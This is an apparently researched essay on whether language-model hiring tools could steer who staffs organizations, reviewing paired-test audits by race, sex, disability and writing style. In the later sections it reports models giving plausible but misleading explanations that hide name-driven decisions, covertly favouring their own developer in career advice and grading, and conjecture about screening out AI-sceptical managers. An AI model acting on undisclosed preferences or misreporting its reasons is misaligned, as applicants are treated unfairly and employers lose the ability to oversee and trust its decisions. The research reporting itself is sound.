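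The speed of the change in this model depends on how long a round lasts. In the popular account, the company promotes people twice a year. If 15% leave each time, about 28% of the staff leave in a year, nearly twice the rate in the examples above. Du, Nordell and Joseph also had no data for several of their settings, such as how many women complain. They varied these settings and got broadly similar patterns, but claim only to show that such mechanisms can produce gaps as large as those in real companies. Like the other simulations, theirs shows what follows from a lasting bias but cannot show that any tool has one.

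### Two feedback loops

All the examples so far keep *w* constant. If the preference were self-reinforcing, hiring bias would not have to level off. The reinforcement could come through the software or through the people it selects.

The software loop starts when an employer trains a tool on its own past hires. Suppose deferential applicants got through slightly more often last year, with a *w* of 1.10. A tool that learns to predict who gets through will score them slightly higher, which by itself only reproduces the old gap. But recruiters start from the top of the list instead of picking at random according to those predictions, so if the candidates were identical in everything else, every deferential applicant would rank above everyone else. Real candidates differ in many ways, so the effect would be much weaker, but it can still widen a small gap. If each new version preserved the old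 preference and added another 10%, *w* would rise from 1.10 to 1.61 by the fifth version, and 62% of new hires would be deferential.

An employer that gives a general-purpose LLM a job description and a pile of applications does not create this loop unless it also supplies past successful applications as examples. Training on later job performance could correct the preference. The favoured applicants were hired with slightly weaker qualifications on average, so they should do slightly worse in the job, and a tool trained on their results would score similar applicants lower. That correction fails if the same software also helps write the performance reviews. The employer also never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

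In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition that does not depend on AI. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations choose people who resemble their existing staff, and those who fit badly leave, so the staff become more alike over time. Steering could start such a cycle, because steered hires would later interview other candidates and attract applicants like themselves.

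Some evidence supports this. *Personality and Organizations* (Schneider and colleagues, 1998) compared the personality profiles of nearly 13,000 managers in 142 organizations and found that managers within an organization resembled each other more than chance would explain. But a comparison made at one time cannot separate selection from the other two processes, or show whether people grew more alike after they joined. *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* (Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, 2025) offers more direct evidence about choice. It found that male supervisors at one firm favoured male bankers, and that women there gained from having female supervisors.

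The human loop is probably weaker than it sounds. Suppose every manager at the insurance company favours candidates of their own kind by a factor of 1.2, on top of the tool's *w* of 1.25. While the staff is half and half, the managers' preferences cancel out. As the deferential share rises, those preferences begin to add to the tool's effect, but in the hiring-only case the share settles at 56.1% instead of 55.6%. Even a factor of 2 would raise it only to 57.4%. If the company then removed the tool, the staff would gradually return to half and half. The shift towards deferential staff might be larger if managers of both kinds tended to prefer the same candidates. This could happen with deference, since managers don't have to be deferential themselves to like deferential subordinates.

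In a second experiment, Du, Nordell and Joseph also tested a loop of this kind, making the bias at each level depend partly on how many men held posts on the level above and partly on attitudes in wider society. They then imposed quotas for women over six rounds of promotion. The gap returned after the quotas ended, even when the quota had been 70%, unless society's attitudes had no influence on the bias. An employer that corrected its shortlists for a year but kept a biased tool would presumably see its gap return too.

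### Consistent preference, random error and mixed biases

A recruiter who makes many random mistakes can be worse for individual applicants than a slightly biased tool, but random mistakes do not shift the makeup of the staff in any particular direction. With the settings of Du, Nordell and Joseph's model, a woman loses about 0.3 points per project to bias, while luck moves her standing up or down by about 10. After 24 projects she has lost about 7 points to bias, which is small beside a typical swing of 49 points from luck. After 240 projects she has lost 72 points, and the typical swing is 155. The loss is ten times as large, but the swing has only tripled, because good and bad luck partly cancel.

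Biases that differ from one recruiter to the next also partly cancel out. Suppose the insurance company has ten recruiters with equal workloads. Five favour deferential writers with a *w* of 1.25, and five favour the others just as strongly. They treat many applicants unfairly, but half the hires are deferential, as they would be with no bias. If six recruiters favour deferential writers and four favour the others, the overall *w* is about 1.05, and six stages run by such recruiters would make the top level 57% deferential. A single tool with a *w* of 1.1 would treat most applicants more evenly than any of these recruiters, but would make the top level 64% deferential. A company that replaced its recruiters with such a tool could therefore make individual decisions fairer and still end up with a more skewed top level.

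How much it matters that one tool replaces many recruiters depends on the trait. Human biases about sex do not fully cancel out, because many people share the same stereotypes, which is why Valian expects a similar pattern across professions. But the direction of the bias can vary. Powell and Butterfield found that, in promotions to top posts in a US federal department, being a woman was, if anything, an advantage. Recruiters probably disagree more about writing style or deference than about sex, so a single tool would make a bigger difference for those traits.

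But the arithmetic gives large effects only if a tool's preference lasts for many years, and it may not. If an update reversed the preference every two years, so that *w* alternated between 1.25 and 0.8, the hiring-only share would never be more than 1.6 points from half. Human preferences can also end abruptly. At the firm Bircan and colleagues studied, much of the gap between men and women disappeared when a new chief executive arrived. A new chief executive would not end the effect of a tool's preference unless the company also changed the tool or stopped following its advice.

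## Paired tests of models as recruiters: race, sex, age and disability

The arithmetic so far depends on models having a lasting preference. Researchers have tested for one by giving language models applications that differ only in a name or a stated characteristic. Most of these experiments concern race and sex, because the law forbids employers to select on either and a name can signal both. Most models released since 2024 have a small preference for women, Black applicants or both, which seems to come largely from post-training.

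### How a paired test works

In a paired test, researchers submit the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the outcomes. Economists have long used this method to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than résumés with typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies the same method to fourteen models.

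Pairing the résumés isolates the cause of a difference in selection rates. In an employer's own records, men and women may differ in experience, in the jobs they apply for and in how they describe themselves, and any of these could explain the difference. Within a pair only the name differs, so if the decisions consistently change with the name, the name is the reason. A name may also suggest a social class or a region, so the cause is not necessarily race or sex alone. The method suits software better than people, because a recruiter who receives the same résumé twice will probably notice, while a model that starts afresh with each request has no record of the earlier one. Researchers can therefore repeat the comparison thousands of times.

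Only pairs in which the two applicants get different outcomes affect the gap between groups. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs. It passed only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, gave different answers in twice as many pairs, but they split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. The name changes more of the newer model's individual decisions, but neither group gains, so only the older model would shift the racial make-up of a workforce.

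Pairing also makes small gaps much easier to find. If changing the name alters 5% of decisions, about 4,000 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap. Comparing two separate groups of applicants, half of whom pass, would require about 39,000 people in each group for the same chance.

A paired test does not represent a real pool of applicants, in which groups may differ in their qualifications or writing style. Researchers usually test a general-purpose model directly, whereas many employers buy a product with the vendor's own instructions, filters and scoring. The test also ends with the model's answer, which a recruiter may ignore. It therefore measures how a model's answers differ between groups under one set of instructions, and an employer's actual selection rates could be quite different.

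### What realistic instructions change

In early paired tests of LLMs, a sentence telling the model not to discriminate removed almost all of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still worked under conditions closer to real hiring. They added names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman to 111 real résumés from IT workers, then asked several models whether to interview each person. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, one of which ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

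Karvonen and Marks tested four open models, which anyone can download, and found a race gap of under 2 points in all of them when the requests were short and simple. They then added a company name, job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models first wrote a short explanation, but it came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For some combinations of model, company and instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

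Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller. Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the Meta text's language about diversity, which might have explained the direction. They found the same direction with texts from General Motors and Palantir.

Part of the change may be due to the different acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test, which left few borderline cases in which a preference could change the outcome, but only 40% in the realistic test. An 11-point gap around that 40% average means that roughly 45% of Black and 34% of White applicants passed, which gives a *w* of about 1.3 and an impact ratio of 0.76. Real shortlists are usually even more selective, so a test that nearly everyone passes is a poor check on a tool that will reject most people.

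The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race or sex, had GPT-4o do the same, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. One belonged to an IT specialist with a military background. The model described the applicant's skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but cited a lack of modern technology-company experience and recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

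Removing names does not solve the problem either. When the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, the open models favoured people from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over people from Georgetown and Emory.

What did work was editing the models from the inside. As an LLM reads, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers (its activations). Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and treated the difference between the averages as the model's internal direction for race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. Then, as the model read each application, they moved its activations along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups:

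*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length one), *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. The edit gives all applicants the same position on the directions for race and sex and leaves most of the other information about them unchanged.

This brought the gaps in the four open models below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the university clues, although the directions came from a separate set of invented texts. Three of the models lost about a point or less on a standard test of general knowledge, and the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points. Gemma's acceptance rate in the realistic test also rose from 54% to 67%, so an employer would have to check more than the gap. The method requires access to the model's internals and prior knowledge of which trait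 to neutralize, so it would not help against a preference that nobody suspects.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, searched the activations of three small open models for a direction that separates experts from beginners. Pushing activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 50% of candidates, but it accepted 75% after a push towards expertise and 25% after a push the other way. Fuentes and Mueller also report that a person's stated race or sex moved the activations along this direction even when the models' answers did not differ. That would help explain why a preference can appear in one test but not another. But they describe the differences by race and sex as not significant in the caption to their main chart, so this finding needs confirmation.

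### The audit of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues covered more models with a simpler test. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model was told to act as an HR manager and answer only yes or no. A similar test for sex covered thirteen of the models, with 48,048 pairs per model.

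| Model | Released | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12, favours White names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | none clear | 5.80, favours women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61, favours Black names | 1.85, favours women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01, favours Black names | 0.84, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | none clear | none clear |
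| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60, favours Black names | 0.67, favours women |

None of the thirteen models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be chance, given how many models the team tested. On sex, ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

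Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024. Other research suggests that its generation did not generally favour men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés to seven early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, the models hired women about 14% more often than men with the same résumé and usually rated them as better qualified. But when asked separately what salary to offer, most of the models offered women slightly less. So a model can favour a group at one stage of hiring and disadvantage it at another.

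Most of the gaps in the audit are small by the standards of the previous section. For the nine models that favoured Black names, *w* lies between about 1.01 and 1.07. If a group made up half the applicants and had a *w* of 1.02 at all six stages, from hiring to the fifth promotion, it would hold 53% of the top posts. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed only a quarter of the candidates. Its 5.8-point gap in favour of women corresponds to a *w* of about 1.26 for women and an impact ratio just under 0.8 for men.

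The gaps may be small partly because the models saw little about the job beyond the company, title and location. Karvonen and Marks found that more detail about the job can make a large difference, but they tested only IT résumés. It is hard to say which set of figures is closer to ordinary use.

The claim about steering requires the direction of the preference to be stable. It has been fairly stable since 2024, but the size of the preference has not. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. An employer that moved from one model to the next would have unintentionally undone some of the earlier effect.

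### Choices between equal candidates

A slight preference matters most when candidates are closely matched. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés from 186 real job descriptions so that they knew the right answer for each pair. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. In the rest, the résumés described the same qualifications in different words and carried different signs of race and sex. The models could pick either candidate or decline to choose.

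When one candidate was better, the strongest models usually picked that person; Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. Most errors were refusals to choose, and the errors favoured the groups at similar rates. When the candidates were equal, the correct response was to decline, but most of the nine models picked someone in more than 10% of cases. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some explanations cited nonexistent advantages, such as better formatting.

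These arbitrary choices differed by group. When an award or membership on the résumé explicitly identified the candidate's group, the models picked White men in 14% of equal pairs and people from the other groups in an average of 24%. This may overstate the preference, because one signal was an award from a national association of professionals from the candidate's group, and an association for White men would look odd on a résumé. The models also picked White men least often when they had to choose, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed.

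Many employers cannot let the software decline to choose. A recruiter who wants 50 names out of 1,000 needs a ranking, and many of the 1,000 will be about equally good. At the insurance company, the software might place the clearly strong and clearly weak applicants correctly and still fill the last 20 places on the shortlist by an irrelevant preference. Castleman and colleagues used synthetic résumés. When they tried real ones, the models did somewhat worse at picking the better candidate.

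### Null results in an audit with Indian applications

Some audits find no overall preference. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open models on applications for 14 jobs in India by giving the same résumés different surnames. Some of the surnames are common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects. The study found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and the models' scores or shortlisting decisions.

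Individual scores still differed sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 out of 100 under the name Rahul Damor, which has a protected-group surname, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the candidate with the protected-group surname 78 and the other 55. Differences that cancel out like this do not change which groups staff an organization, though they would matter a great deal to an applicant scored 30 instead of 70.

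In a second test, Roy and colleagues used first names associated with five ethnic groups. Three of the models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

Roy and colleagues warn that a lack of significant findings does not make a model neutral. Their test may have been too small to detect small gaps, since they used one basic résumé for each job, whereas Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs to establish gaps of half a point. Yes-or-no decisions can also hide differences that appear in scores. When a software engineer's résumé lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test that doesn't register that loss could easily miss the effect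 of a name, yet an employer who ranks people by score would act on the difference.

The same models had a much stronger preference for the second résumé they saw. When Roy and colleagues showed them two résumés, all four picked the better one far more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time if it came first. If an employer's system presented applicants in alphabetical order, such a model would favour people whose names come late in the alphabet.

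### What post-training adds

The instructions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments forbade the preferences the models showed, so those preferences cannot have come from the employer's wishes. The best evidence on their source is in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which compares ordinary chatbots with the raw models developers built them from.

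Wang and colleagues had 29 models each make 70,800 choices between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. The two candidates also had different qualifications, so this was not strictly a paired test. The team used statistical methods to estimate separately how much each characteristic changed the odds of being chosen.

The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, which means a woman would be chosen over such a man about 53 times out of 100. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, which could affect who gets senior posts if employers use the same models to fill them.

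Wang and colleagues could also test the raw versions of ten of the post-trained models. Their figures imply that post-training raised the advantage for women from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%. Because each comparison keeps the underlying model the same, this is good evidence that post-training caused the changes.

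It is less clear that post-training made candidates' race, sex or disability matter more relative to their qualifications. The raw models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained almost none of their decisions. Post-training made the weight on each qualification between 3.4 and 4.5 times as large. It also multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the disability penalty by 2.5. So relative to the weights on qualifications, the two advantages grew modestly and the disability penalty shrank.

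Wang and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. In the safety part of the post-training data, 5.8% of examples mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The difference is larger among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This fits the results, but nobody has yet retrained a model on more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappears.

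The models' preferences are often weaker than those of human employers. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled applicants than to otherwise similar people. An employer that switched to an LLM might therefore discriminate less on race and disability.

Researchers have paid less attention to age in these tests. Bone and colleagues compared models and found that post-training reduced callbacks for older applicants, which suggests a similar origin for an effect that several models share.

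A developer's training choices can therefore give employers' decisions a consistent bias that no employer requested. This can happen without the employers' knowledge, and adding a sentence to the model's instructions may not remove the bias. This supports the second step of the claim about steering, at least for some models and some traits, though the bias is usually slight.

The paired tests do not show that any developer intended the result. Training meant to stop models from discriminating against women and Black people may have overcorrected, as Castleman and colleagues suggest, while developers may have focused less on discrimination against disabled people. Competing developers in the United States and China have produced models with similar preferences, which shared methods explain better than a secret plan does. There is also no obvious beneficiary. Somewhat more women and somewhat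 fewer disabled people might reach the insurance company's shortlist, but neither change would make its future managers more likely to do what the model's developer wants.

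## Model preferences that have nothing to do with protected groups

Paired tests mostly vary race, sex, age and disability. None of these makes an employee especially useful to someone who wants control, but writing style, career history and opinions might. Fewer experiments test these traits, and several of them concern advice or grading instead of hiring. The largest effect so far is a preference for text written by a language model.

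### Résumés that a language model wrote

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text by people or other models. It matters in hiring because many applicants now use LLMs to write their résumés and many employers use LLMs to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés written before LLMs were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest of the document. The same model then compared the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

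Eight of the nine models usually picked their own summaries over the applicants'. Xu and colleagues report the difference between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the applicant's, so their figure of 82% for GPT-4o means that it picked its own about 91 times in 100 and the applicant's about 9 times.

A model might pick its own summary simply because it is better written, so the team controlled for quality in two ways. First, it adjusted statistically for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The 82% for GPT-4o includes this adjustment. The other large models had gaps of at least 67%, while Mistral-7B had 28% and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had none. Second, 18 people each judged 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three models in this check consistently chose their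 own summaries, even where people thought the applicant's was better.

The main experiment still has a weakness, because the model wrote its summary from the whole résumé but the evaluator saw only the two summaries. In one example, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and analytical skills, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. A human recruiter who saw nothing else could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's version.

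A later test avoided most of this problem by having the models polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing facts. The preference was weaker but did not disappear, and GPT-4o picked its own version an estimated 74% of the time. This figure is probably a better guide to what happens when applicants use a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

The preference was much weaker when both summaries came from models. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own. Llama 3.3 70B had no clear preference. So the bias mainly disadvantages people who write their own summaries, not those who use a different chatbot from the employer's. The term "self-preference" is slightly misleading, since much of the effect seems to be a preference for LLM prose in general.

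Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, which were five applicants' originals and, for each applicant, a version with a summary written by the evaluating model. Averaged across three evaluators, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Read as ratios, these figures give a *w* of 1.23 to 1.60 and an impact ratio of 0.81 to 0.63. However, the paper sometimes uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. If it does so here, *w* would be higher and the impact ratio lower.

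This preference is stronger than most of the race and sex preferences in current models, but its effect on an organization's staff depends on how many applicants use an LLM. If half the insurance company's applicants used one and *w* were 1.6, they would make up 62% of those who passed. If 90% used one, they would make up 94%. The preference would still be unfair to the remaining applicants, but it would hardly change the staff. Applicants can also start using an LLM within a few minutes, while they can't acquire a personality or a political outlook that quickly.

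The team tried two remedies: an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and a majority vote between the evaluator and two small models with little or no self-preference. The table converts the results into the number of times in 100 that each model, or its panel, picked the model's own summary over an equally good human one.

| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
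|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 81 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 65 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

The vote worked better, but that may have been because one of the small models chose almost at random. Its choices had almost no relation to the measured features of the text. A panel like that would dilute any preference, including a sensible one for the better candidate, so an employer would have to check that the panel could still pick out good applicants.

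### Experience, price and prestige

A model that scores applicants has to weigh experience against price and reputation, even if the employer never says how. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) estimates these weights for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that uses the model. They invented 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining different levels of skill, experience, price and other features, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. The model scored every pair out of 10. Because the features varied independently, the average difference in score between junior and mid-level developers, for example, shows the effect of experience alone.

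Most of the weights look sensible. Too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and having the wrong technical skills lowered it by 0.7. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06, and having worked at a small company instead of a large one lowered it by 0.04. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the penalty for a bachelor's degree is less than 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the lead of 0.2 that the simulations of women's careers needed to produce their well-known result.

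The weight on price is stranger, because developers who asked for less than the €400 a day the clients offered lost points, as did those who asked for more. The penalties ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. One of the model's explanations was that a low rate might indicate limited experience, although every profile stated the developer's years of experience. Marking down cheaper developers counts as steering, since a client who names a budget has not asked the software to do so.

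These results come from one model and mainly one occupation, though a smaller test with copywriters gave similar results. Skills and demographic traits both counted for more when the model ranked profiles side by side. An employer that checks a tool's scores could therefore miss a preference that appears only in its rankings.

The name of a university may matter more than the level of the degree. *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024) concluded that models of the time strongly favored a few elite universities for key jobs in the technology industry. Human recruiters often have the same bias, so using such a model might not change who gets hired.

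### Preferences that favour AI companies and AI jobs

None of the preferences described so far clearly benefits an AI company. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that might. They define value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's wishes, and call it covert if the model does not disclose the influence. They use "values" to mean preferences that follow some general principle, such as favouring one company, and do not claim that a model pursues them in every situation.

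They ran paired tests, changing one detail of a question and collecting many answers to each version. No single answer can be shown to be biased in this way, but the share of biased answers can be estimated. Suppose a fraction *b* of the answers always give the favoured result, and the rest give it as often as they would without the detail, which is *p*₀ of the time. The favoured result then appears with frequency *p*₁ = *b* + (1 − *b*)*p*₀, so

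*b* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

If the detail raises the favoured result from 50% of answers to 75%, half the answers must have been biased. Betley and colleagues measured how much of this bias the models disclosed by classifying what each model wrote, usually in a summary of the reasoning that precedes its answer. Wherever possible, they assumed that the answers admitting a bias were the biased ones, so their estimates of covert bias are minimums.

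The test closest to personnel decisions concerns a job offer. The user is a research engineer with interesting work at one AI company and an offer from another, where the pay is better and they would lead a small team, but the work is duller. The user asks only for relevant research papers and a short summary of each. Another model then scored how strongly each summary argued for staying or leaving. Anthropic's Claude models all presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models had no such bias, and Google's Gemini had a slight bias against Google.

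Claude Fable 5's answers show how this happened. A well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful, which makes the offer easier to accept. The model cited this paper in 50% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. It also summarized the paper in a way that was slightly more favourable to leaving. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most other models mentioned one less than 1% of the time.

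In another test, coding agents (AI systems that can run programs and edit files) chose the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to four different models, so a fair grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent picked answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. In 250 runs per agent on each set of questions, neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices.

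An instruction to load only the questions and answers removed the bias from both agents. An employer could similarly exclude a column that names an applicant's previous employer, but that would not help if the information was spread through the text of a résumé.

Betley and colleagues urge caution about these results. Many of the effects are small, and some of the tasks are artificial. They developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first, which could make those models look worse than others. A model might show no bias towards its developer because it has no preference for that company, so the results do not show which developer is better at preventing leakage. Newer models generally had less bias.

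The results don't show that Anthropic planted the preference either. Its published constitution for Claude describes the company's mission and says Claude is central to its commercial success, and Betley and colleagues suggest that training on such passages could produce a bias as a side effect. But the same document says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. An accident of training is therefore a plausible explanation, even though the company would benefit from the preference.

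A broader preference, for AI in general, would benefit the whole AI industry. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five investments, subjects to study, careers and business ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and in 61% of those about careers, usually in first place. There is no correct rate for recommending AI, so this result shows only that the models mention it often.

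Trabelsi and colleagues had a better benchmark for their salary test. They used US government records of standard pay to match AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state and industry, then swapped the titles within each pair and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.07). The test could not isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the rest of the title usually changed too.

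The study's most direct implication is that an employer that used such estimates to set salaries might overpay its AI staff, which could attract more of them. The study did not test whether models select people who work on AI or like using it.

### Choices between equal options

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, a dataset or the professor's CV. Every model approved all the requests when they came one at a time, but when only one of two people could receive the material, the models had strong preferences about where the recipient came from.

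Three large models favoured people from the Global South, broadly the poorer regions of the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models did the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B chose people from the Global South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%. The large models' preference was weak or absent when the two people came from equally rich countries, so these models were responding mostly to national income. AlDahoul and colleagues could not establish whether size, training data or post-training explains the difference between large and small models.

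Academic rank, unlike country of origin, does not overlap with protected categories. When choosing among a student, a doctoral candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a professor, most models favoured the doctoral candidate. GPT-4o did so in all but one of 1,568 choices. This may be a reasonable view of who needs a paper most, and it is weak evidence of whom the model would hire.

Asking a model to choose at random may not keep such preferences out of its choices. Betley and colleagues had models score 100 leisure activities and then asked them to choose at random between pairs of them. Without any tools, GPT-5.5's choices closely followed its earlier scores, with a correlation of 0.82 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Giving it a clock, which it could have used as a source of random numbers, reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model often checked the time before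 deciding which activity an odd or even number would stand for. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Two Claude models at their highest reasoning setting showed no clear bias.

The models mostly presented these choices as random. Their scores may partly reflect what is good for the user, since the activities they scored low were often risky or expensive. Whatever the reason, the insurance company should fill the last 20 places on its shortlist using a spreadsheet, which can pick names at random, rather than a chatbot.

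### Who could benefit

A preference helps someone gain control only if it serves that person's interests and affects who gets a post. Few of these findings clearly meet both conditions. The Claude models' bias towards Anthropic would benefit a particular company, but it appeared in career advice and grading, not in the selection of staff. It could still affect who applies, and if many engineers asked a model whether to accept an offer, its developer might find recruitment slightly easier. The bias would be more worrying if it also favoured applicants who had worked for the developer or used its products, but the experiment did not test this.

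Self-preference affects selection, at least in simulation, and it gives applicants a reason to pay for a chatbot. The benefit to any one vendor is doubtful because the models also favoured each other's writing. People who use a chatbot for their résumé are also unlikely to be loyal to the company that made it. AI companies therefore gain customers but no obvious influence over the employer.

The penalty for low prices, the preference for doctoral candidates and GPT-5.5's choices of leisure activity look like quirks that serve nobody by themselves, but someone who knows about a quirk can use it. Suppose a group wanted to get its members into the insurance company's management and discovered what the software rewarded. The group could tell them which chatbot to use for their résumés and what salary to ask for. It would not need access to the model or the employer's settings, and its members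 would look like any other well-prepared applicants. This is conjecture, and the advantage would last only until other applicants learned the same tricks.

### Opinions, dissent and deference

Applicants' opinions are closer to what Stalin's personnel office is supposed to have selected for, but there is little evidence about how models treat them. In an early experiment, Veldanda and colleagues (2023) varied applicants' political orientation, race, sex and pregnancy status, and asked three chatbots whether each résumé suited a type of job. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) summarizes the result as "limited bias" across political views, which could mean a small effect or almost none. The chatbots are now several generations old, and their yes-or-no answers may have hidden small differences.

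*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a closer test, which varies applicants' attitude to AI. It uses 566 real résumés, each with a self-introduction that does not mention AI. An LLM rewrites each introduction to express a particular level of trust in AI, without changing the qualifications. A model then compares the versions. The sceptical applicants stress verification, accountability and human oversight without being hostile to AI, and many employers would consider those priorities strengths.

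This design is suited to testing the earlier conjecture that software might fill a company with managers who are happy to hand decisions to AI. A model that consistently marked down sceptics of AI would filter out the people most likely to check its work, which would benefit the companies that sell AI. But the preference would have to appear in ordinary applications too, and most of those probably contain nothing about whether the applicant trusts AI.

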